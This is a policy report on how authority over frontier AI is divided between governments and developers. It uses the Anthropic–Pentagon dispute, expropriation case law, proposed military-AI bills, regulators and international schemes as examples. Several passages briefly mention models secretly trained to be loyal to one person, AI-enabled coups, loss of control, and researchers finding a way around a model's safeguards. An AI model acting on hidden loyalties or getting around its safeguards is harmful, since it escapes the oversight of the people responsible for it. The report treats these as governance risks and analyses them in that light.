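AI resembles both nuclear technology and encryption software. Officials can find the huge data centers that train frontier models, much as they can find a uranium enrichment plant. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the weights can spread as easily as encryption software did. This history suggests that governments will have more success controlling hosted models and the hardware behind them than weights that anyone can download.

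### How tribunals date a gradual expropriation

Lawyers have had to put dates on gradual change because compensation can depend on the date. Many investment treaties require a government to pay a foreign investor if it expropriates the investor's property, whether by outright seizure or by "creeping" expropriation, a series of measures with the same effect. Tribunals at ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes, have decided many of these claims.

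In *Siemens v. Argentina* (2007), a Siemens subsidiary had contracted to build and run a system for identity cards and immigration control. After a change of government, Argentina stopped parts of the work and demanded a new contract. According to Quimbee's *Siemens A.G. v. Argentine Republic*, the interior ministry agreed to revised terms, and Siemens expected final approval in December 2000, but it did not come. The next spring, the ministry, under new leadership, denied knowing about those terms and made a different offer. In May 2001, Argentina ended the contract by decree.

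Argentina argued that the earlier measures could not be part of an expropriation, because the contract would have survived if the two sides had reached a deal. The tribunal agreed that no expropriation occurs if the process stops early enough, but this one had continued to the end. It compared the final step to the straw that breaks the camel's back, since earlier straws may have no visible effect and still contribute to the break. The tribunal held that the expropriation occurred with the decree, when the measures taken together were enough to amount to one.

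Two other parts of the tribunal's reasoning are useful for AI. The tribunal judged the measures by their effect on the investor and did not require proof that Argentina had intended to expropriate. It also distinguished acts of public authority from things any customer might do, such as paying late. By that test, Hegseth was acting as a customer when he requested an "any lawful use" clause, but the supply chain designation and Lutnick's letter were exercises of public authority.

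In *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), the tribunal chose the start of the process instead. An investment company had bought more than 15,000 hectares on the Pacific coast in 1970 to build a resort and homes. On May 5, 1978, Costa Rica issued a decree expropriating the land for a national park. It then left the company in possession but unpaid for almost 22 years. *The Santa Elena Case* notes that the government did not get title until the tribunal made its award.

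Both sides agreed that Costa Rica had expropriated the land but disputed when. The company wanted its current value, which it first put at $41.2 million. Costa Rica argued for an earlier date, 1978, when it said the land was worth $1.9 million. The ICSID tribunal held that international law has no "precise or automatic criterion" for the date. It asked when the government's interference had made the owner's rights practically useless, and chose the day of the 1978 decree, because after that nobody could develop the land or sell it for much. It valued the land at $4.15 million and awarded $16 million, including interest.

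Both tribunals ruled knowing how events had turned out. The *Santa Elena* tribunal reasoned that a decree like Costa Rica's can count as the taking if the government does not complete the process within a reasonable time. On May 6, 1978, nobody could have known whether the government would do so. If Costa Rica had canceled the park a month later, the same decree might have been a brief nuisance.

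An American developer generally cannot use these treaties against its own government, but the tribunals' questions can still be applied to Anthropic. Lutnick's June letter made the company's right to sell Fable 5 useless for 18 days. That probably would not qualify as a deprivation, which must be more than "merely ephemeral" according to an earlier decision quoted by the *Santa Elena* tribunal. The exclusion from military work has lasted since March but left most of Anthropic's business intact.

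### Ratings and counts in research on democracy

Political scientists similarly disagree about whether democracy is declining around the world. Well-known indices show a decline since the early 2010s. These indices rely heavily on expert ratings, such as a score for the fairness of an election on a five-point scale.

*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) checked this trend against facts that require less judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. A government that has rigged the system should lose less often. The paper also measured violations of term limits and killings of journalists, according to Democracy Digest's *Democratic backsliding is real, but hard to measure*. Across the world as a whole, these indicators had barely changed.

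Little and Meng suggested that experts may have become harsher judges because they kept hearing that democracy was in trouble. They also acknowledged that leaders may now weaken democracy in ways only human judgment can detect. For example, a president can weaken democracy by pressuring television stations to drop critics, without canceling an election or killing a reporter.

*Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* cites Ukraine after Russia's invasion of Crimea as a reason to be suspicious of expert ratings of democracy. Ukraine had fairly free elections, varied media and no arrests of opposition leaders, yet the experts at V-Dem, a large project that rates democracies, recorded a decline. The article's explanation for this is speculative.

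In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Gorokhovskaia (2024) defended the ratings of Freedom House, where she works. She argued that they differ from Little and Meng's results because they cover a wider range of indicators, including many that are hard to count. The defense is reasonable, but it does not show that the experts judge the hard-to-count ones correctly.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) tried to combine the two methods by using observable facts to predict what the experts' scores should be. It found some backsliding, but later and milder than some of the original indices suggested. Freedom House's ratings were the furthest from the recent facts. On average, democracy had either stayed level or declined modestly.

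Little and Meng's *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024) reports that everyone in the debate agrees that at least some countries are backsliding, and that the disagreement is over the global average. Observers of AI could similarly mistake one company's bad year for a change across the whole industry.

Their election test, which treats a ruling party losing and leaving office as a sign of democracy, can also be adapted to developers. If a developer refuses an official request and suffers no harm, that is a sign that developers still have authority. The public record for 2026 is not encouraging. Anthropic refused a contract term, and the department excluded it. It also reportedly refused to pause a release, and Lutnick restricted two of its models. But when a whole industry objected to the General Services Administration's draft clause, the agency dropped the terms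 companies disliked most and punished nobody. These cases suggest that developers are safer refusing as a group, although three cases are too few to establish a trend.

### The six decision rights over two years

*A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Democratic Erosion Consortium, 2025) describes a third method, recording individual events. Event data can show how erosion and resistance happen in practice, but they are hard to combine into a single score. This method suits AI better than an index does because there are so few developers and so many kinds of government measure.

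The table below is this report's own application of that method, not taken from the sources. A change is formal if it rests on a legal instrument, such as an order, contract or license requirement. It is practical if companies changed their behavior without a legal duty to do so.

| Decision right | January 2025 | January 2026 | December 2026 | The change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The developer | The developer, though Hegseth has ordered "any lawful use" terms | For military work, the government, within the law and any limits it accepts; otherwise the developer | Formal; in force; general among military suppliers, as far as their contracts are known |
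| Changes and shut-off | The developer for hosted models; the operator for installed copies | The same | The same, but agencies must try to stop vendors from disabling systems the military depends on | Formal for agencies, unknown for contracts; in force and untested in court; general |
| Choice of customers | The developer and its resellers | The same | The same, except that contractors may not deliver Claude to the Department of War | Formal; one designation upheld, the other struck down; one firm |
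| Release date | The developer | The developer | The developer, often after a voluntary government review | Practical; in force and untested in court; general among participating developers of closed models |
| Access by foreigners | The developer, within export law | The same | The same, after an 18-day license requirement in June | Formal; reversed by the government; one firm |
| Ownership | Private | Private | Private | None; public stakes are only proposals |

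The government has most clearly gained control over which uses are permitted in military work. It has more influence over release dates than it had a year ago, but no general legal power to set them. Ownership has not changed, and the legal status of foreigners' access has returned to what it was originally.

Someone filling in this table from the news on the evening of February 27 would have wrongly written that Hegseth now decided which military contractors could do business with Anthropic. The reported ban had no legal basis, so the requirement of a valid legal instrument would have kept it from being recorded as a formal change. But customers and agencies reacted to the news at once, and a purely legal record would have missed those effects.

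A stricter rule could reduce such errors. Suppose a change counts as a transfer of authority only if it has lasted six months, affects at least two developers, and would be costly for a developer to refuse. The results in early December would be:

- **Military uses** pass. Hegseth gave his order almost 11 months ago, OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic paid heavily for refusing.
- **Release dates** do not pass yet. The review framework is four months old, and nobody outside the government knows what would happen to a company that declined to take part.
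- **The exclusion of Anthropic** fails because it affects only one developer.
- **Foreign access** fails because the restriction lasted 18 days and also affected only one developer.

The six-month limit is arbitrary. With a three-month limit, the release framework would pass the duration test. The rule is also too strict about single companies. Every other supplier saw what happened to Anthropic, and a penalty on one firm can change how all of them negotiate.

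A table with three dates leaves out what happened between them. A column for June 20, 2026 would show the Commerce Department holding the right to decide on foreign access to Anthropic's two best models, and in effect on everyone's access. By July the company had that right back. An observer could therefore have overestimated the change by looking only in June or missed it by looking only in December.

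A reversal also does not always restore the earlier position. For example, Anthropic continued to coordinate with officials over Mythos 5. A power that officials used once and might use again does not fit well in the table.

The review framework and much of the text of the military contracts are not public. The Cairo Review reports that the Commerce Department also took down a web page about new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI shortly after posting it.

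This skews the table. Anthropic appears in it so often because it fought, and its lawsuits made emails and sworn declarations public. A developer that quietly gave officials a veto would leave no public record, so the most complete transfer of authority might be the hardest to see. Little and Meng's caveat about subtle decline applies even more strongly here, because political scientists can at least observe elections.

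Outsiders could look for signs of a secret agreement by recording how long each developer waits between giving a model to its first partners and selling it to the public. If the wait grew at every company in the review and stayed the same for open-weight developers, which are not in it, the review would be the likely cause. But companies also delay models for their own reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, and too few frontier models are released each year for a reliable comparison.

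Ball's predictions show how hard it is, even for a well-informed observer, to judge events as they happen. He wrote on March 2 that the dispute might be partly resolved "within a day", but nine months later it was still in court. He also predicted that the political risk would make it more expensive for AI companies to raise money, but Anthropic's stock offering in November succeeded. However, he had allowed for an exception if AI improved very quickly, which he thought likely, and nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the dispute.

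Later events can still change how historians interpret Hegseth's actions on February 27. If the full D.C. Circuit rehears Anthropic's case and rules for the company, the exclusion may look like an overreach that the courts corrected. If the court refuses to rehear it and a later secretary excludes two more developers, historians may date the transfer of authority to February 27, much as the *Santa Elena* tribunal chose the day of the first decree. Anyone keeping such a table should therefore set the criteria in advance, date each entry, and add later corrections without erasing the original judgment.

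## Proposed rules and institutions for sharing authority

People who propose new rules for frontier AI disagree about who has the right to decide what the government does with it. Some think elected officials should direct a technology this powerful. Others see a company's refusal as a useful check on the state. Still others think neither officials nor executives can claim much authority until Congress passes a law.

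### Officials, companies or Congress

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, called the company's limits on Claude "undemocratic". According to Lawfare, he said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply, and that no company should dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". The principle is sound, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. But Congress had passed few substantive rules on military AI, so Michael's argument left nearly every choice to his own department.

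In *Remarks at UT on the Pentagon/Anthropic situation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended Anthropic's right to refuse. He argued that if the Pentagon disliked the company's limits, it could have canceled the contract and hired a competitor.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, warns in his Hyperdimensional essay against assuming that democratic control, meaning control by the people, is the same as control by the government. Officials can, for example, classify a program that most voters would oppose, or use an old law for a purpose Congress never considered. A company that refuses to help may then be acting more in line with what the public wants than the officials are.

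Companies, however, do not answer to voters. The moral views of Anthropic's founders may not match public opinion, and the next company to refuse may have very different values. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, imagines xAI refusing to help a more normal administration in 2029 with asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks the president should be free to drop xAI, and many people who supported Anthropic's refusal would probably agree.

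Whether a company's refusal amounts to setting policy depends largely on how easily the government can replace the company. If four developers sell similar models, the government can buy from another, and the company that refuses is only deciding what it will take part in. A refusal by the sole supplier comes much closer to setting policy. Dean Ball says Claude was the only language model available for classified work until shortly before the dispute. He agrees with the department that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, should not decide alone when autonomous weapons are ready for use, according to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), a summary of an interview.

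Rozenshtein proposes legislation because Anthropic's refusal could not restrain the government for long. Another developer would supply a model without the limits. A statute would bind the department whichever model it bought and whoever was president. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) also calls on lawmakers to get involved.

Legislation would not end every dispute. If Congress expressly allowed the military to analyze purchased location data on Americans, the practice would have democratic approval, but Anthropic might still object to it. Rozenshtein accepts that the company could then decline the work and lose the business, and he thinks neither side should be able to conscript the other.

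### Statutes on military use

Rozenshtein wants Congress to write rules for both the military and the companies that sell it AI. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, and what companies must or must not build into them. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six bills that senators introduced in May and June 2026. The bills mainly regulate the department rather than its suppliers.

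| Bill | Sponsors | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons and Reed | Testing and certification of autonomous weapons, with exemptions for some systems that the secretary finds "safer and more reliable" |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | A designated commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans on three uses of AI, with a waiver for one of them |
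| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Documentation, audits and notice to Congress, which officials can delay for security reasons |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Design and testing rules that keep people in control of force |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly and Cotton | Assessment of how AI affects the skills and judgment of military personnel |

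Several of these ideas are in the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Republican majority accepted text that largely follows the bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats.

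Section 1647 of the draft would give commanders and operators "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the situation it operates in. The department would also have to sort systems into two tiers by risk, test them in realistic conditions and record their failures. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of AI, and was not trying to keep it out of weapons.

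The committee's draft bans letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgment. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill has the same bans but, unlike the draft, would let the secretary waive the ban on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances if the system made no more errors than people doing a similar job. This is close to Anthropic's position that Claude was not yet reliable enough, except that the secretary, not the developer, would judge the test results.

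The draft is weaker on surveillance. The Arms Control Association finds the draft's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. A ban that does not clearly cover purchased data would leave out the practice that worried Anthropic most.

The House version would leave more to the department. One section would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Another would require the department to update its directive on autonomous weapons and extend it to AI that recommends or influences decisions about the use of force.

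By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, while the Senate had only its committee's text, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). That month, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to put robust limits in the final law. Congress had not passed the law by early December, and it is unclear which AI sections will survive.

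Under a law like this, Congress would set the limits and the secretary would apply them. People harmed by a violation would find it hard to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and others who feared government surveillance could not sue because they could not show that they were certain to be surveilled. Enforcement would therefore depend mostly on Congress's hearings and control over funding, and on testers inside the department. The administration has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would do the testing.

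The main objection to the weapons rules is that human judgment can become a formality. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets. An officer who has to approve one every minute or two can press the stop button, as section 1647 requires, but has little time to decide whether to press it. Supporters can reply that the Senate draft also requires training in how to question and override a system's output. That training would help officers who have time to use it, but it would not give them more time, and none of the bills addresses the pace of operations.

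*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes requiring the executive branch to get Congress's approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Officials would have to explain a new use before it starts, even if it poses dangers that lawmakers did not foresee and so would have left off a list of bans. Congress often fails to act, so a useful system might wait for years. However, delay is partly the purpose, and most government uses of AI would not need approval.

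Whether such approval binds the executive may depend on its legal form. The Coons-Reed bill would exempt certain weapons if officials notify Congress and it does not object. But the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot veto an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. The secretary might be free to ignore an objection in any other form. A law that prohibited a deployment until Congress passed a second law approving it would avoid this problem, because the deployment would remain prohibited if Congress did nothing.

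### Ball's procurement clause

Ball's own remedy would not need Congress. The Department of War would add a clause to its purchasing regulations for AI in classified settings. The clause would bar prime contractors from imposing policy limits on the military or accepting them from subcontractors, but it would still allow technical limits.

Under the clause's waiver procedure, a subcontractor whose terms included a policy limit would have to waive that limit for the government within a set period. Ball's outline includes no way for officials to exempt a limit they consider sensible.

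The department would decide which limits count as policy. It could require a supplier to drop a term as a condition of classified work, but it could not force the supplier to continue that work. A developer that refused would lose the classified work but keep its other customers, including military contractors that use its systems for unclassified and commercial business. The developer could object when the department proposed the clause, since new purchasing rules normally go through public comment. Objecting later would be harder for a subcontractor, which has no contract with the government and usually depends on the prime contractor to bring a claim.

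For classified work, where outsiders can see least, the clause gives the department nearly everything Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded. But its consequences for the developer are much milder than those of the supply chain designation, which keeps Anthropic out of military products generally, whether or not the work is classified. The clause would apply equally to every supplier and would not involve declaring any of them a national security risk.

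The clause makes the most sense alongside a statute. Ball writes that legal limits on the government's use of AI will be of "paramount importance", and he applauds the developers for caring about surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the department adopted his clause and Congress did nothing, the private limits would disappear from classified work before any public ones replaced them.

### Supervising the company

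Rules on government use do not address developers that release dangerous models or fail to protect their weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on these risks should apply to large developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses. Ball compares this to banking, where examiners check whether a bank has enough capital, competent managers and working controls, rather than approving each loan.

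An examiner supervising a frontier developer might ask who can copy the weights, how the company tests its models and what it does with models it has not released. A rule that applies only when a product goes on sale would not cover the company's internal use of unreleased models. Supervising the company also avoids defining a dangerous model in a statute, which is difficult when developers release new models every few weeks.

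A banking supervisor can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and a bank that disagrees can get a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court. An AI supervisor could have the same powers. But much of banking supervision happens informally and in private, and supervisors can fail to act in time or use their influence for purposes other than safety. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but did not make it fix them in time to prevent its failure in March 2023. In the 2010s, some bank regulators pressed banks to drop payday lenders, which were legal businesses.

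The second danger is especially relevant to AI. An official with power over every part of a developer's operations could hint that the next examination would go better if the company accepted a military contract. Ball wants oversight to stay modest. Congress could also forbid supervisors to consider a developer's dealings with the government. Because a hint is hard to prove, the ban would work better if supervisors also had to put their demands in writing.

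Another way to limit officials' influence is to give much of the regulatory work to private bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize and oversee private organizations that certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer that disliked a certifier's rules could decline certification and accept the legal risk.

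An article in Lawfare describes a second version, a self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind all frontier developers with the force of law, and says that the executive branch is considering one. The stockbroking industry already has such an organization. A developer could appeal a decision to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect the biggest companies to capture the organization, or the organization to stifle the industry. The article argues that careful design of the organization's governance and the agency's oversight can limit both risks. That is plausible, but there are so few frontier developers that it would be hard to find experts who have not worked for one.

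### A regulator that can block a release

On June 10, 2026, Amodei called for binding rules on frontier models, like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. He wrote that if a model did not meet high safety standards, its release "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in effect reversed one of Anthropic's releases under export law, without a published standard.

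Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) describes how a regulator with such a power might work. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would focus on four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up any of the other three.

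The framework sets no numerical threshold of its own for catastrophic harm. It refers to a material contribution to "significant death, injury, or damage" and recommends a definition in line with California's SB 53, which sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

Developers would test for the four dangers and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would get access to their most capable models and publish its own review, including any disagreements. Under the enforcement option that Anthropic describes in most detail, the agency could act in four situations:

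- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in use.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic also lists optional protections for developers. For example, the agency might have to win a lawsuit before imposing any of these measures, except for temporary orders against imminent dangers, which would expire unless a court upheld them. It might also have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers that objected could get fast court review.

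These rules would probably have kept Fable 5 on sale in June. Amazon's researchers had found a narrow way around its safeguards, which falls far short of a finding of catastrophic risk. If officials had seen an emergency, they could have obtained a temporary order but would have had to defend it to a judge. Anthropic benefits from such protections, and its proposal deserves the same suspicion as any company's draft of its own regulations. But the company is also asking for a legal power to stop its products, which no American statute now clearly gives anyone.

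The weakest part of the plan is an optional rule that would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If the government's experts thought a model could help someone make a pathogen, they would have to wait for the developer or its evaluator to reach the same conclusion. This would give developers a reason to hire lenient evaluators. Anthropic suggests licensing and rating evaluators, paying them from a common fund, and assigning them at random in high-stakes cases. It adds that government evaluators could eventually take over the job. The restriction would then do less harm, because public employees could make the finding that triggers action.

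Some people will object to any power to block releases because officials might use it to favor one company or slow the whole industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group with its own plan for federal rules, suggests an answer in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which says that the Trump administration is already preventing releases regularly, "based on unspecified criteria". The public record shows only a few cases, such as Fable 5 and the limited launch of GPT-5.6, but even a few show that developers already face this power. A statute would at least specify what standard they must meet and where they can appeal.

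Ball's certification plan would protect developers from lawsuits in return for accepting rules. Anthropic proposes in its framework that compliance should not bring immunity, and that Congress should leave state laws in place unless it enacts a federal system at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures. Under this approach, courts would keep some authority over developers even if the regulator was too lenient.

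### Inspectors, chips and an allied project

A national regulator cannot stop a dangerous training run abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions that would reinforce one another, two of them modeled on nuclear controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons.

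| Institution | Who would decide | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A national regulator | Require risk assessments and data center audits, and eventually approve training runs and releases |
| International AI Agency | Member states, through the agency | Promote access to AI and check that national rules meet common standards |
| Secure Chips Agreement | The states that supply advanced chips | Refuse chips to countries whose rules the agency has not certified |
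| Allied public-private partnership | The US, allied governments and companies | Carry out frontier training at shared, heavily guarded sites |

The plan depends on controlling the supply of chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain rely on one to three companies worldwide, while each of the nuclear goods under international control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A regulator could therefore deny chips to a developer that broke the rules, and suppliers could deny them to a country. To look for secret training runs, an auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data center. A chip that did not respond in time might be in use for an unreported run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing.

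A developer could challenge its national regulator in court, but a country would have to rely on diplomacy. At the IAEA, a board of 35 countries decides whether a member has broken its commitments and can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

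Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend mainly on increasing computing power, and acknowledges that better algorithms would weaken the case for these institutions. Countries would use a threshold of about 10^26 operations to decide which training runs need scrutiny. Anthropic already uses a tenth of that in its framework, and expects that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Regulators can easily lower a threshold, but each reduction adds smaller data centers that they have to monitor.

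The physicist Steven Koonin (2026) argues that controls on frontier development differ fundamentally from earlier controls on dual-use technology in what inspectors can verify. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but counting chips does not show AI inspectors what a model has learned or whether someone has copied it. Belfield's agency could still detect the largest training runs, which is useful if those are the most dangerous ones. It could do little about published weights or a country that made enough of its own chips.

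The allied partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot worked, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier training to large technology companies or to rival national programs. It would also give allies a formal role that they lacked in June, when an American letter cut off their access to Fable 5. The value of that role would depend on the partnership's charter. If Washington could still restrict access by itself, Britain and Canada might suddenly lose a system they were paying for.

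Combining the leading developers into a single project leaves customers, and employees who object to the project's work, with no competitor to go to. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that whoever controls the most advanced AI might be able to seize power without the soldiers and officials that coups have always needed. They recommend rules against such misuse, audits to find models secretly trained to be loyal to one person, access to advanced AI for several independent bodies, and more oversight of frontier projects. In a single project, this could mean that courts and legislators use the same models as the president and can inspect how the project trained those models.

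A model trained to refuse illegitimate orders would be another safeguard, but it fits badly with current American policy. The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's practice of training refusals into Claude as a form of manipulation that can justify excluding a supplier. Officials running a public project could train a model to refuse their own illegitimate orders, but they could also remove those refusals, and only a law or a partner with a veto could make removal difficult.

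British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a much looser arrangement, the **Manchester Compact**, on November 30, 2026. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Unlike an allied partnership, the G20 includes both the United States and China. The governments would make the decisions, and if they agreed only to principles, nobody could order a developer to do anything or challenge a government that ignored the compact.

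A promise to keep humans in control also does not specify which humans, so Hegseth and Amodei could both have signed it in February. The compact could still be useful if it made incident reports routine, because governments would then learn about a failure in another country's model before it affected their own users.

### One refusal under four proposals

In the earlier example, a base security office wants to use purchased phone location data to profile about 6,000 people who stopped near its fence. The department's lawyers say the search is lawful, though others dispute this. The developer refuses to allow it under its ban on mass surveillance of Americans.

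Ball's clause covers only classified settings. A base security office may well use an unclassified system, where the developer could keep its ban. On a classified network, the ban is clearly a policy limit, so the developer would have to waive it by a deadline or lose the work. The search would go ahead with its model or a competitor's. Refusing would delay the department by a few weeks but would not help the 6,000 residents.

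**Anthropic's regulator.** The agency could neither stop the search nor order the developer to help, because profiling people near a fence is not one of the four catastrophic dangers. The developer would get some indirect protection, because if the agency had to treat equally capable models alike, an angry official could not use it to delay the company's next release. The Department of War could still exclude the company under procurement law.

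**The allied partnership.** If the partnership had absorbed all the other frontier projects, the department could not turn to a comparable model elsewhere. Whether the search went ahead would depend on the partnership's charter. If the charter required the partners to agree on surveillance uses, Canada could block an American search of American residents, which Congress would be unlikely to accept. If it let each government decide how to use the shared model at home, the search would go ahead, and the developer's former engineers would have no contract to invoke.

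**A surveillance statute.** Congress could regulate the search itself. If the final defense law bans using AI to profile people in the United States and covers purchased data, the lawyers could not approve the search with any vendor's model, and the developer would not need to refuse. If the law leaves out purchased data, the department can argue that Congress considered the subject and allowed the search. The developer could still decline the work, but it would have a harder time persuading the public that it was acting because Congress had not.

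Even a clear ban could be enforced only if someone noticed violations, and neither the residents nor the developer of an installed copy would be likely to notice them. Congress could require the department to log every search of this kind and let an inspector general read the logs.
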